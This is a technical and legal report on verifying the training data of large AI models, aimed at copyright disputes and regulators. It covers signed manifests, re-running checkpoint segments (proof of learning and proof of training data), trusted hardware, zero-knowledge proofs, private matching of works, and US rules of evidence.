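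Developers can reduce this risk by adding a quantum-resistant signature now. SLH-DSA, a US standard from 2024, depends only on the security of hash functions. For existing records, a developer can have the old signature and its timestamp timestamped again with a stronger method while the old method is still secure. The choice of hash matters too. One example in C2PA's guidance uses SHA-1, although researchers in 2017 made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

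### Who uses this for large models

There is little public evidence that anyone has used these tools to record and sign a large model's full training set. The published tests of AIBoMGen, Sentry and Atlas don't include pretraining a large commercial model. Spoczynski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SLSA was beginning to see some use for fine-tuning. Google's Model Transparency project proposes using Sigstore and SLSA for AI, and a related open-source project signs finished models. A signature on a finished model can be used to check that nobody has swapped the file, but not to find out what data the model was trained on.

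Vandendriessche and colleagues report that three common training services, Google Colab, Amazon SageMaker and Kaggle Notebooks, have no built-in way to track where a model's data came from. They also cite a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software.

The Allen Institute has published Olmo 3's data, so anyone can hash the files. Those hashes would record what the institute publishes now, but a log entry made before training would be better evidence of what it had then. Data Leverage attributes the limited use of attestations partly to their cost and unsolved design questions. It also says evaluating models has much more momentum and funding than documenting their data.

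A developer may also keep signed records without announcing it. A plaintiff should therefore ask in discovery for dataset manifests, roots, signing logs and the history of the storage system.

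## Checking a training record by repeating parts of the training

A signed manifest that predates training shows which data the developer had, but not that this data produced the model. A checker can test whether it did by loading one of the developer's checkpoints, repeating the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the record is probably false or incomplete.

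### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this check as a way to settle who owns a model. A thief who copies the final weights doesn't have the checkpoints that led to them, so the real developer can prove ownership by producing the training record.

The record contains the model's weights saved at regular intervals (checkpoints), the data items used in each step, hashes of those items, and the training settings. The checker re-runs some of the segments between checkpoints. Rounding differences mean the re-run weights rarely match the recorded ones exactly, so the checker sets a tolerance and accepts a segment if the difference falls within it.

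Jia and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers. They measured the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. For the smaller classifier, re-running one step gave an error of about 0.001, while re-running the whole training gave about 0.96, even with the same starting weights and data order. The copy was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model. A setting that makes some operations repeatable reduced the error only to 0.57. A checker therefore learns much more from re-running short segments than from re-running the whole training.

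The record must also account for the starting weights. If the developer claims they were random, the checker can test whether they look random. The smaller classifier's weights no longer passed this test after an average of seven training steps. If the developer started from another model, that model needs its own proof. SpeakLeash could not complete this chain of proofs for Bielik, which it built on a Mistral model.

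Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included the method's inventors, later found ways to make false records that passed the check using a fraction of the computation honest training takes. They concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better theory of how training works.

### Proof of training data

To settle ownership, it is enough that faking a record costs as much as training the model. Regulators and courts need a stricter test, because a rich developer might willingly pay that much to hide pirated books. Choi and colleagues designed proof of training data to catch such a developer. The developer does the following:

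1. It hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. It feeds the seed into public random-number generators, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. It holds back the last items in that order as a validation set, which the model never trains on.
3. It trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment.
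4. It gives the checker the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

The checker then tests the record:

1. The checker confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. The checker recomputes the seed from the data and rejects the record if the starting weights don't match.
3. For every segment, the checker runs cheap tests on about 1% of the data and lists any segment that looks suspicious.
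4. The checker adds some randomly chosen segments to the list.
5. The checker re-runs every segment on the list and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.

The seed depends on every item, so deleting one book from the dataset after training would change both the starting weights and the order of the remaining items. The checkpoints would then no longer match the record. This makes it very hard for a developer to train a model first and then assemble a cleaner dataset that appears to have produced it.

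### Using a model's brief overfitting

The most distinctive of the low-compute tests relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. Choi and colleagues score an item by subtracting its loss from the average loss on the validation set. Suppose that average stays at 3.00 while the loss on a news article falls from 3.02 at one checkpoint to 2.90 at the next. The article's score rises from −0.02 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on it between the two checkpoints.

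One article's score could rise by chance, as in membership inference, so the checker pools many items from a segment. If the recorded order were wrong, each item's score would have a 50% chance of rising by more than the median for the whole dataset. The chance of at least 70 out of 100 scores doing so would be about one in 25,000. The checker can also count the items whose scores rise as little as those of unseen text to estimate how much of a segment the developer skipped.

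For each segment, the checker computes losses on four samples, each equal to 1% of the data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same item, so these tests use 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the computation used in the original training.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens from the OpenWebText dataset. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, trained on the Pile. The overfitting was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training. The table shows the kinds of false record they simulated.

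| False record | Smallest case tested | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two training runs joined into one | One join | A sudden jump in the weights, and no trace of the data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints | Invented checkpoints after the fifth genuine one | No overfitting to the recorded data |
| Undeclared extra data | About 3% extra text in one segment (Pythia), or 5% extra computer code (GPT-2) | Re-running the segment |
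| Data listed but not used | 5% of a segment (GPT-2) | The overfitting test, which flags the segment for re-running |

These amounts are large compared with a book. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% of a segment was roughly the length of 190 novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations.

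The overfitting test can't find undeclared data on its own, because the checker doesn't know which text to score. If a novelist supplied her book, the checker could score its passages at every checkpoint and look for a sudden improvement.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training in which the model learns from its own scored answers. Those answers don't exist when training starts, so the developer can't include them in the seed.

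Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, found a weakness in the overfitting test. They made targeted changes to a language model's training while keeping its score on the test within the normal range, and 86% of the attempts changed the model's answer as intended. They didn't try these changes against the full protocol, so the result doesn't refute it, but a checker shouldn't accept a record based on the overfitting test alone.

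### How many segments to re-run

If a developer falsified a share *s* of the segments and the checker re-runs *k* at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculate that re-running 29 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a record that is 10% false. A single altered segment is much harder to find. In their training runs, checking ten segments would have caught it only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

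Tests of the method used small models with at most about 500,000 weights. When 10% of a run was fake and the checker re-ran ten segments, 31% to 47% of the false records passed, although the predicted maximum was about 35%. Trying to detect fakes from training statistics alone worked little better than chance when the fakes copied statistics from genuine training.

The checker should choose the segments only after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints, because a developer that knew which segments would be checked could falsify the rest without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that each segment must start from the weights where the previous one ended, and that the last must end at the submitted model. Otherwise a developer could present genuine segments from a different run.

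Random selection suits claims about the dataset as a whole. If the record lists a particular book as training data, the checker can simply repeat the segment that contains it. A claim that the developer excluded the book is much harder to verify, because any segment the checker skips could contain it.

### The cost of re-running 1%

Re-running 1% of Olmo 3's 56-day, $2.75 million training would take the same 1,024 processors about 13 hours and cost $27,500. The cheap tests on every segment would add about $37,000, for a total of roughly $64,000, not counting storage and staff.

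How much the checker learns for this money depends on the number of segments. If the developer had divided the run into 3,000 segments, 1% would be 30, enough for a 96% chance of catching a record that was 10% false. With only 300 segments, 1% would be three, and the chance would fall to 27%. If only one segment were false, the checker would have a 1% chance of finding it in either case.

Shorter segments require more storage. At 64 gigabytes each, 3,000 checkpoints of the larger Olmo 3 model would fill 192 terabytes. The checker also needs the optimizer state (the running averages that the training program uses to adjust the weights), which would add considerably to the total.

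Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by choosing segments to check after each pass through the data and deleting the others. But a developer that knows how many segments the checker will choose can tell when the checks are over, and could falsify everything after that.

Several checkers may want to repeat the work independently. Su and colleagues estimate that having a committee of five audit 1% of a fine-tuning run would add 3.1% to the computation needed for the run, and that auditing 5% would add 14.3%.

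### Why identical code gives different weights on different chips

The order of addition can change a computed sum, and different chips add in different orders. *Verde* (2025) attributes this partly to differences in the number of cores and amount of memory, which affect how a chip divides a calculation.

Chips can also round at different points. Suppose two chips keep three significant digits and calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. A chip that rounds after multiplying gets 5.61, and then 0.01 after subtracting. A chip that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia's processors that do much of the matrix arithmetic, store intermediate results in ways that differ between designs. Fixing the order of addition in software therefore isn't enough to make all chips produce the same result.

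A tolerance wide enough for these differences can also allow a false record to pass. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that checkers usually reduce the difference between two checkpoints to a single number, so several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a segment passed even though only the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine.

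Tampering is harder to detect when the repeated segments are longer. When Su and colleagues compared weights after every step, none of their targeted changes to a language model succeeded undetected. With 2,000-step segments, they had to tolerate such large differences in the weights that all of the changes succeeded undetected.

Their own method compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates from the data, using the whole range of differences instead of one overall distance. It blocked every targeted change they tried, even with 2,000-step segments. They calibrated it on ten types of processor, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and it wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honestly reported segments. These are the best results so far for checking with a tolerance, but the tests covered fine-tuning, and pretraining may behave differently.

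### Training that anyone can repeat exactly

If a re-run has to match exactly, the checker doesn't need to set a tolerance for small differences. Adding even one undeclared book to a segment would almost certainly change some of the weights, so re-running that segment on the declared data would expose the addition.

A deterministic training system like DeepSeek's may reproduce its results only on the same kind of hardware, which a checker may not have, especially years later. Two projects from 2026 make results match across different chips.

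*OPEN-1B*, from the company Gensyn, makes training repeatable by imposing the same order of operations and the same rounding rules on every machine. Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens and published a hash for every step, so anyone who replays a step can compare the result. At the speeds Gensyn reports, one Nvidia H100 would take about 15 minutes per step and almost two and a half years for all of the roughly 85,000 steps, so the company proposes that many people each check a few. The software that makes the operations repeatable is proprietary, and a court might want an independent version before relying on it.

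*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes the rounding differences by making the sums exact, so their order no longer matters. The method uses 4-bit numbers, which are so coarse that processors often add their products without rounding. In the paper's tests, 99.2% of results were simple enough to be exact in any order. The software identifies which results are certain to be exact and recalculates the others more carefully. An 8-billion-weight model trained for 200 steps ended up with identical weights on AMD and Nvidia processors, though a full pretraining run would be a much longer test.

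The next table applies the reported slowdowns to Olmo 3's $2.75 million training cost. The comparison is rough because the methods use different number formats.

| Method | Reported slowdown | Added cost | Hardware the checker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, checked with a tolerance | None | None | Any suitable hardware, after calibration |
| Deterministic mode in Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software | 2% | $55,000 | The same hardware and setup |
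| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | 11.8% to 60.5% with larger inputs | $0.3 million to $1.7 million | AMD or Nvidia processors that support the 4-bit format |
| Fixed operations (*OPEN-1B*) | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long | $11.6 million to $16 million | Nvidia or Apple graphics processors, or ordinary processors |

This increase applies to the whole run, even if nobody ever checks it. Few developers would voluntarily accept a fivefold increase. They are more likely to accept 12%, particularly if they expect to be sued.

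### Who could do the checking

The checker needs the training data, weights, code and suitable processors, and most developers treat the first three as secret. Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer could disclose only hashes in advance and load the matching data and weights when the check begins.

US federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, and a protective order could bar the expert from sharing the training data with the plaintiff. Re-running 1% of the training of a model like Olmo 3 would cost little compared with the millions of dollars that OpenAI says it has spent on producing evidence. For cases where the expert can't get enough processors, Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer repeat a segment on its own machines and save more checkpoints along the way, so that the expert can check a shorter piece.

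The EU's AI Office has ruled out work-by-work checks, but re-running random segments of training is better suited to finding a large source that a provider left out of its summary. A provider might dispute whether the Office's powers cover its full dataset and every checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would collect training data, license it to developers and verify that they used nothing else. Developers would have less to disclose because the trust would already hold the data. For agreements between countries, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts the idea of re-running random parts of a declared training run.

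**An embedded evaluator.** In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, each with its own scope. Such evaluators are well placed to repeat parts of the training, but only if their agreements give them access to the datasets and checkpoints and let them run training jobs. Permission to test models or review safety decisions would not be enough. Both companies can also redact some information from the evaluators' reports, which might remove details a rightsholder needs. A court or regulator should read the agreement before relying on an embedded evaluator's statement about training data.

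## Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs of training

An expert who repeats part of a training run has to see the data and the weights, which most developers treat as secrets. Two other methods let a developer link a dataset to a model without revealing either. The developer can train the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation and can sign a statement of what it ran. The developer can also produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the hidden data. Secure hardware adds little overhead to training, at least on one machine, but the checker has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with access to the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust, but they add far more overhead.

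### How a processor vouches for a training run

Until recently, most trusted execution environments protected programs on a computer's main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside such an environment is often impractical because training needs graphics processors. Intel and AMD now make processors that can protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia has extended the protection to graphics processors such as the H100, the type that trained Olmo 3. According to *PAL*M*, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure support this hardware.

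The system in *PAL*M* combines Intel's protected virtual machines with one H100. A training run goes as follows:

1. Before the virtual machine starts, Intel's hardware and firmware hash its contents, including the training program.
2. The graphics processor supplies signed evidence of its own firmware and settings, and the two processors set up an encrypted connection.
3. The program hashes the dataset, the settings and the model's architecture as it loads them.
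4. It trains the model and hashes the result.
5. The main processor puts all the hashes in a report, and a separate protected program from Intel checks the report and signs it.

A checker verifies the signature on the report and compares the hardware details with reference values from Intel and Nvidia. She then compares the hash of the finished model with that of the disputed model. She doesn't need the training data or the weights, as long as someone she trusts can supply the disputed model's hash.

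The checker also has to know what the training program does. A dishonest developer could write one that reads an extra folder without hashing it. That program's hash would differ from the honest version's, but the checker would notice only if she knew the honest version's hash. Someone therefore has to review the source code, compile it and publish the resulting hash. Rebuilding and comparing hashes works well for the training program, although it rarely works for the model itself.

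If the reviewed program has no other way to read data, the signed report covers everything the program read. The report can then support a claim that particular data was not used in that run, which a signed manifest alone can't do.

Someone who uses only a chatbot never sees the model file, so the *PAL*M* system can also sign a statement that a particular model produced a particular answer. If the model's hash is the same in this statement and the training statement, the answer came from the model whose training the hardware recorded. In simulated sessions of 50 prompts, this extra work took 4% to 11% of the total time.

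### Hashing the data as the program reads it

A large dataset won't fit in the protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk that the developer controls. If the program hashed the whole dataset first and trained on it afterwards, the developer could swap files in between. The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it for training.

Training programs usually read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. *PAL*M* uses a multiset hash instead, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime:

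H = h(b₁) × h(b₂) × … × h(bₙ) mod q

Suppose three records become 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, whatever order the records are read in. If the program reads the second record twice, the product is 525 and the remainder is 8, which reveals the repeat. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the developer can't substitute a different record when asked for a specific one.

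The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. With the data on disk, training took 425 minutes, compared with 401 without the hashing. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, hashing and signing added about three seconds. When they fine-tuned three models with about 4 billion to 8 billion weights, the extra work took at most 2.3% of the total time.

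This method adds relatively more time to dataset cleaning. Hashing a record took about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task, but preparing one took only about 4 milliseconds, so hashing made up 38% of the total time. A developer has to do this only once for each version of the dataset.

At the speed of the GPT-2 test, one processor core would take about 152 days to hash the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Splitting the work across 1,024 cores would reduce that to under four hours, which is short compared with a 56-day training run.

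### From one machine to a whole cluster

These measurements come from a single graphics processor. Their baseline is a machine already running in Intel's protected mode, so they exclude the overhead of the mode itself. Olmo 3's training used 1,024 graphics processors, which exchanged results at every step. In a protected cluster, the processors would have to encrypt that traffic whenever it left a chip, and the traffic grows as processors are added.

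A cluster also produces many signed reports. If each machine held eight graphics processors, someone checking Olmo 3 would need reports from 128 machines and evidence that they had worked on the same model. *PAL*M* suggests that each machine could report on its own share of the data, because multiset hashes are easy to combine. It leaves open what to do if one machine misbehaves, and treats distributed training as future work. Secure hardware is therefore much closer to certifying fine-tuning on one machine than to certifying the pretraining of a frontier model.

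Developers with older graphics processors could use the mixed design in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, which keeps the model, the random numbers and the checking program inside a protected main processor. An ordinary graphics processor does the heavy calculations, and the protected processor checks them by recalculating a random selection of the results. The design is for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one record, but the same division of work could suit other kinds of training.

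### Who can touch the machine

A signed hardware report is reliable only if the signing key stays secret, so the checker has to trust Intel and Nvidia to protect their keys. The checker also has to trust them to write sound firmware and supply correct reference values. *PAL*M* uses a software tool to confirm that its protocol resists forgery and replayed reports, but assumes that the chips work as described. The paper also excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing.

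Physical attacks have since become harder to dismiss. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) notes that chip makers encrypt memory partly to stop people from tapping the connection between processor and memory. Research from 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access can defeat this protection on some devices, and in some cases obtain the keys that sign attestation reports. A developer with such a key could sign a report for a training run that never took place.

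This is a serious weakness when the developer is the suspect, because large developers often control the buildings where they train. A report from an independent data centre deserves more weight than one from the developer's own, especially if the data centre logs who enters the machine room.

The date also matters, because someone who extracts a key in 2027 could use it to forge a report about training in 2026. As with signed manifests, a public log entry made at the time of the run guards against this. An expert should ask which processor and firmware signed the report, whether researchers have broken that type of device, and whether the chip maker has withdrawn its key.

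### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a protected chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a method many of these proofs use. Sumcheck suits neural networks because much of their computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums.

Suppose a developer claims that four secret numbers add up to 10. The numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the formula 1 + 2x + y produces all of them when x and y are each 0 or 1. The developer adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the checker the result, 3 + 4x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they total 10.

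The checker then picks a random number, say x = 5, for which 3 + 4x is 23. The developer has to show that the original formula's two values at x = 5 add up to 23. It sends 11 + y, which is 11 at y = 0 and 12 at y = 1. The checker picks another random number, y = 7, for which 11 + y is 18, and uses the developer's earlier commitment to confirm that the original formula also gives 18 at x = 5 and y = 7.

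If the developer had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line passes that round only if the checker happens to pick the point where it crosses the true one. Real systems choose from so many numbers that this is practically impossible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions also hide the messages, which would otherwise reveal something about the underlying numbers.

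### What a proof of training has to cover

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, express the claim behind a proof of training in three equations, which in simplified notation are:

C_D = Com(D, r)

C_M = Com(M, s)

M = Train(D)

The developer publishes the training algorithm and two commitments, C_D = Com(D; r) and C_M = Com(M; s), where Com is a commitment scheme, D is the dataset, M is the model, and r and s are secret random numbers. It then proves that it knows a dataset and a model that match the commitments, and that running the algorithm on that dataset produces that model.

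One proof-of-training system covers XGBoost, which builds a model from many small decision trees. Given the finished trees, a checker can confirm that each one follows from the data without repeating the whole process of building them. Proofs of neural network training generally have to verify the training run step by step.

Akgül and colleagues do this for fine-tuning. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting model and the training program. The proof for each step then covers four facts:

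- The examples in the step belong to the committed dataset.
- The calculated changes follow from those examples.
- The program applied the changes according to the stated rules.
- The step began with the weights that the previous step produced.

The system then folds all the step proofs into one. In the team's tests, the final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds. When the researchers altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, the proof failed.

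These systems can't easily certify a model that already exists. The proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary training doesn't use. Akgül and colleagues therefore changed the arithmetic and approximated some functions, which made the model about 2% to 3% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

A mathematically sound method can still have a faulty implementation. Melissaris and colleagues report that earlier systems had gaps that let a cheating developer depart from the correct training. One danger is overflow, where the arithmetic wraps around after a maximum value, like a clock, so a false result can look correct unless the program checks the size of every number. A court should ask for an independent review of the proof software as well as the proof.

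### Why the cost grows with the run

A developer could use undeclared data in any training step it didn't prove, so every step needs a proof. The total computation for proving is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the computation needed to prove one. Folding the proofs together reduces the checker's work but not the developer's.

Kaizen, a 2024 system for zero-knowledge proofs of training, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10.1 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B had 23,852 steps, which would take about 248 days to prove at that rate. This estimate doesn't account for the language model having about 100 times as many weights as the image network.

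Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so many computing resources. AI processors are fast because they calculate with low-precision numbers, often 8 or 16 bits long, while many proof systems use exact numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result, which ordinary training soon discards. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fit on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the program worked through the model one layer at a time.

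Developers can reduce the computation required if they train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Suppose one layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A common method called LoRA leaves this grid unchanged and trains two thin grids, whose product it adds to the original. If each thin grid is eight numbers wide, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as the original.

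With adapters of this width, Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step, and 31.2 seconds with adapters twice as wide. One of their datasets had 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps at 64 examples per step, so proving one pass through it would take nearly 15 hours. Xia and colleagues list the size of the underlying model as not reported, which makes the speed hard to compare with that of other systems.

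VeriLoRA, another adapter system, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to Olmo 3, proving its $2.75 million training run would cost about $2.75 billion. The cost might well be higher, since pretraining changes all the weights, not just an adapter's.

Checking a proof can also take considerable time. In Xia and colleagues' tests of VeriLoRA, checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as producing it. Liu and Sharma, whose system re-runs only some of the training steps, describe step-by-step zero-knowledge proofs as usually too slow to be practical.

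### A proof about the finished model

zkLLMPoT appears to avoid this problem. Liang and colleagues report that it takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training lasted. The "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training", but the proof covers how the finished model performs on a chosen text and doesn't establish which data trained it.

The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the developer then commits to the weights. After that, the auditor chooses the text. The developer runs the model once on the text and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score. The developer can't prepare the model for the test because it can't change the weights after seeing the text.

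| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network with 10.1 million weights | One training step | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | Adapters for language models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | Small adapters; size of the main model not reported | One fine-tuning step and the origin of its examples in a committed dataset | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
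| zkLLMPoT | Language model with 13 billion weights | The finished model's score on one text of 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

The 131 seconds is also an estimate. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the times. Committing to the weights takes longer, roughly half an hour for a model of this size, but the developer only has to do it once.

If one company trained a model on licensed medical journals and another trained on pirated copies of the same journals, both models might predict a new medical article equally well, and both companies could truthfully prove their scores. Neither proof would show whether the training data was licensed or pirated. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

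The system could still help a rightsholder who needs a model's token probabilities for a membership test. The developer could prove the model's loss on a page of her novel without releasing the weights, so she wouldn't have to trust the developer's figure. Scoring 13 matched pairs of short passages would take about 57 minutes, at 131 seconds per passage. The result would have the same statistical weaknesses as any other membership test.

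She would also have to confirm that the developer had committed to the model it sells. A separate proof can show that a committed model produced a given answer. Xia and colleagues cite one system that takes just under 15 minutes to produce such a proof for a 2,048-token text and a model with 13 billion weights.

### Proving a fact about the whole dataset

A regulator may need to know only about the dataset as a whole, not individual works. For example, it might ask whether women make up about half of the people in a medical dataset, or whether health records make up less than 5% of the training data. Property attestation lets a developer prove such a fact without handing over the data.

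*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that a proof of a dataset's properties must also show that the model was trained on that dataset. Otherwise, a developer could prove that one dataset was balanced and train the model on another.

One proposal is to split the data between two independent servers. To split the number 7, for example, the developer could give 9 to one server and 8 to the other. These add up to 17, and the last digit is the original number. Neither share alone reveals it. Together, the servers can calculate the proportion of women in the data, then train the model on the same shares. The method fails if the servers' operators secretly pool their shares, so different companies should run the two servers.

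Training this way takes a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest a first test that takes less. The checker trains many small models, some on data with the required proportion and some on data without it. She then trains another program to tell the two groups apart by their weights and runs it on the developer's model. The checker can set this test to wrongly accept 5% of models, and a developer that fails can ask for the full cryptographic check. The experiments used fairly small models, including one that estimated age from X-rays of hands.

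Secure hardware can do the same on larger datasets. The *PAL*M* system calculated the distribution of a property across all of BookCorpus in about 339 minutes, and measuring and signing added only a few seconds when the data fitted in memory. Akgül and colleagues' proofs can enforce limits during fine-tuning, such as a maximum share of medical examples, and show compliance without revealing which examples the developer used.

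The same approach could support an exclusion claim. If every record in the committed dataset has a source label, a developer could prove that the number labelled "LibGen" is zero, and use a proof of training to show that the model was trained on that dataset.

### Matching works in private

A publisher may be unwilling to send its unpublished archive to a developer, while the developer won't show the publisher its dataset. Private set intersection lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest.

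In one version, software turns each text into a number, and each side masks the numbers with its own secret key. Suppose an article becomes 5, the publisher's key is 3 and the developer's is 7. To mask a number, each side raises it to the power of its key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. The publisher gets 10 and sends it to the developer, which masks it again and gets 14. If the developer has the same article, it starts with 5, gets 17 and sends that to the publisher, which masks it again and also gets 14. The match shows that both sides hold the article. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can practically undo the other's mask.

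This doesn't stop a developer from leaving the disputed articles out of the comparison. The developer would also have to prove that the numbers it entered came from the dataset it committed to before training. Akgül and colleagues' system includes a related tool for proving that an example belongs to a committed dataset without revealing which entry it is. Alternatively, both sides could send their files to a reviewed program in a trusted execution environment. The program would recompute the commitment, compare the texts and release only the matches.

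The second option is probably easier for long works, because the program could standardize the text and compare it sentence by sentence. It would still miss whatever a hash tree of sentences misses.

A rival could pose as a rightsholder and submit millions of web pages to map the developer's sources. A court could prevent this by limiting each search to works the claimant has shown it owns. With that limit, private matching would answer much of the secrecy objection to a public index. If the developer had also tied the committed dataset to its model, the novelist could get a far more reliable answer about her book than the developer's word that it had found nothing.

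### False labels and earlier training

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a file went into a training run, but, like signed manifests, they can't show that the file's label was true. If an engineer labels a LibGen book "purchased", a proof that no record is labeled "LibGen" will still be valid.

Developers could narrow this gap by collecting data inside a trusted execution environment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) explains that such a system can show that a program fetched data from a particular website, but not that the data is correct. Similarly, it could confirm a page's address, but not that the site had the author's permission.

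The steps between collection and training need their own proofs, because a developer could otherwise alter the files before training. Balan and colleagues proposed linking the proof for each stage to the proof for the next, but in 2025 they knew of no complete system that did so.

The same difficulty arises with models that build on other models. Akgül and colleagues' proof starts from a public model and covers only the fine-tuning that follows. A developer that starts from random weights and proves every later stage can rule out undeclared earlier training of its own model. But if another model wrote some of the training data, the proof doesn't cover the data used to train that other model.

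## How courts and regulators can weigh the evidence

In a US federal court, a judge has to admit a manifest, a hardware report or an expert's test before a jury can consider it. The Federal Rules of Evidence make it fairly easy to show that a record is genuine and harder to get an expert's method accepted. An admitted record can still be incomplete or wrong, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

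### Admitting hashes, logs and manifests

Under Rule 901, a party authenticates an item by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. For computer output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses whether an item is genuine with whether it is reliable. The distinction matters for training logs because a genuine log can still omit half the data.

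Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to authenticate many electronic records with a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) covers copies. If an examiner copies a developer's dataset and certifies that the copy's hash matches the original's, the court can treat the copy as authentic. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, such as a training platform's signed list of inputs. The other side must get notice and can still dispute everything except the need for a live witness. An examiner who certifies a hash usually knows only what was on the disk, so the certificate doesn't show that anyone trained a model on that data.

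A manifest may also be hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. The rules exempt an opponent's own statements, so the novelist can use the developer's manifest against it. A developer that offers its own manifest needs an exception, usually the one for business records in Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge must have made the record at about the time of the events, as a regular practice of the business, and the judge can still exclude it if the opponent shows that it is untrustworthy. A manifest that the training system produces for every run is much more likely to pass this test than one that an engineer compiles after the lawsuit begins, which would probably fail. Hashes and timestamps that a machine computes without human input often aren't hearsay, because no person made the statement.

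Rule 803(7) is the most useful of these rules for an exclusion claim. If a business regularly records a kind of event, a party can offer the lack of an entry as evidence that the event didn't happen. A developer could use its logs to argue that it never loaded LibGen, but only if it logged every dataset it loaded.

### Expert methods and the stalled Rule 707

Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the 2023 version spells out this standard because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert decision, judges also consider whether researchers have tested and published the method, how often it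 errs, and whether the field accepts it.

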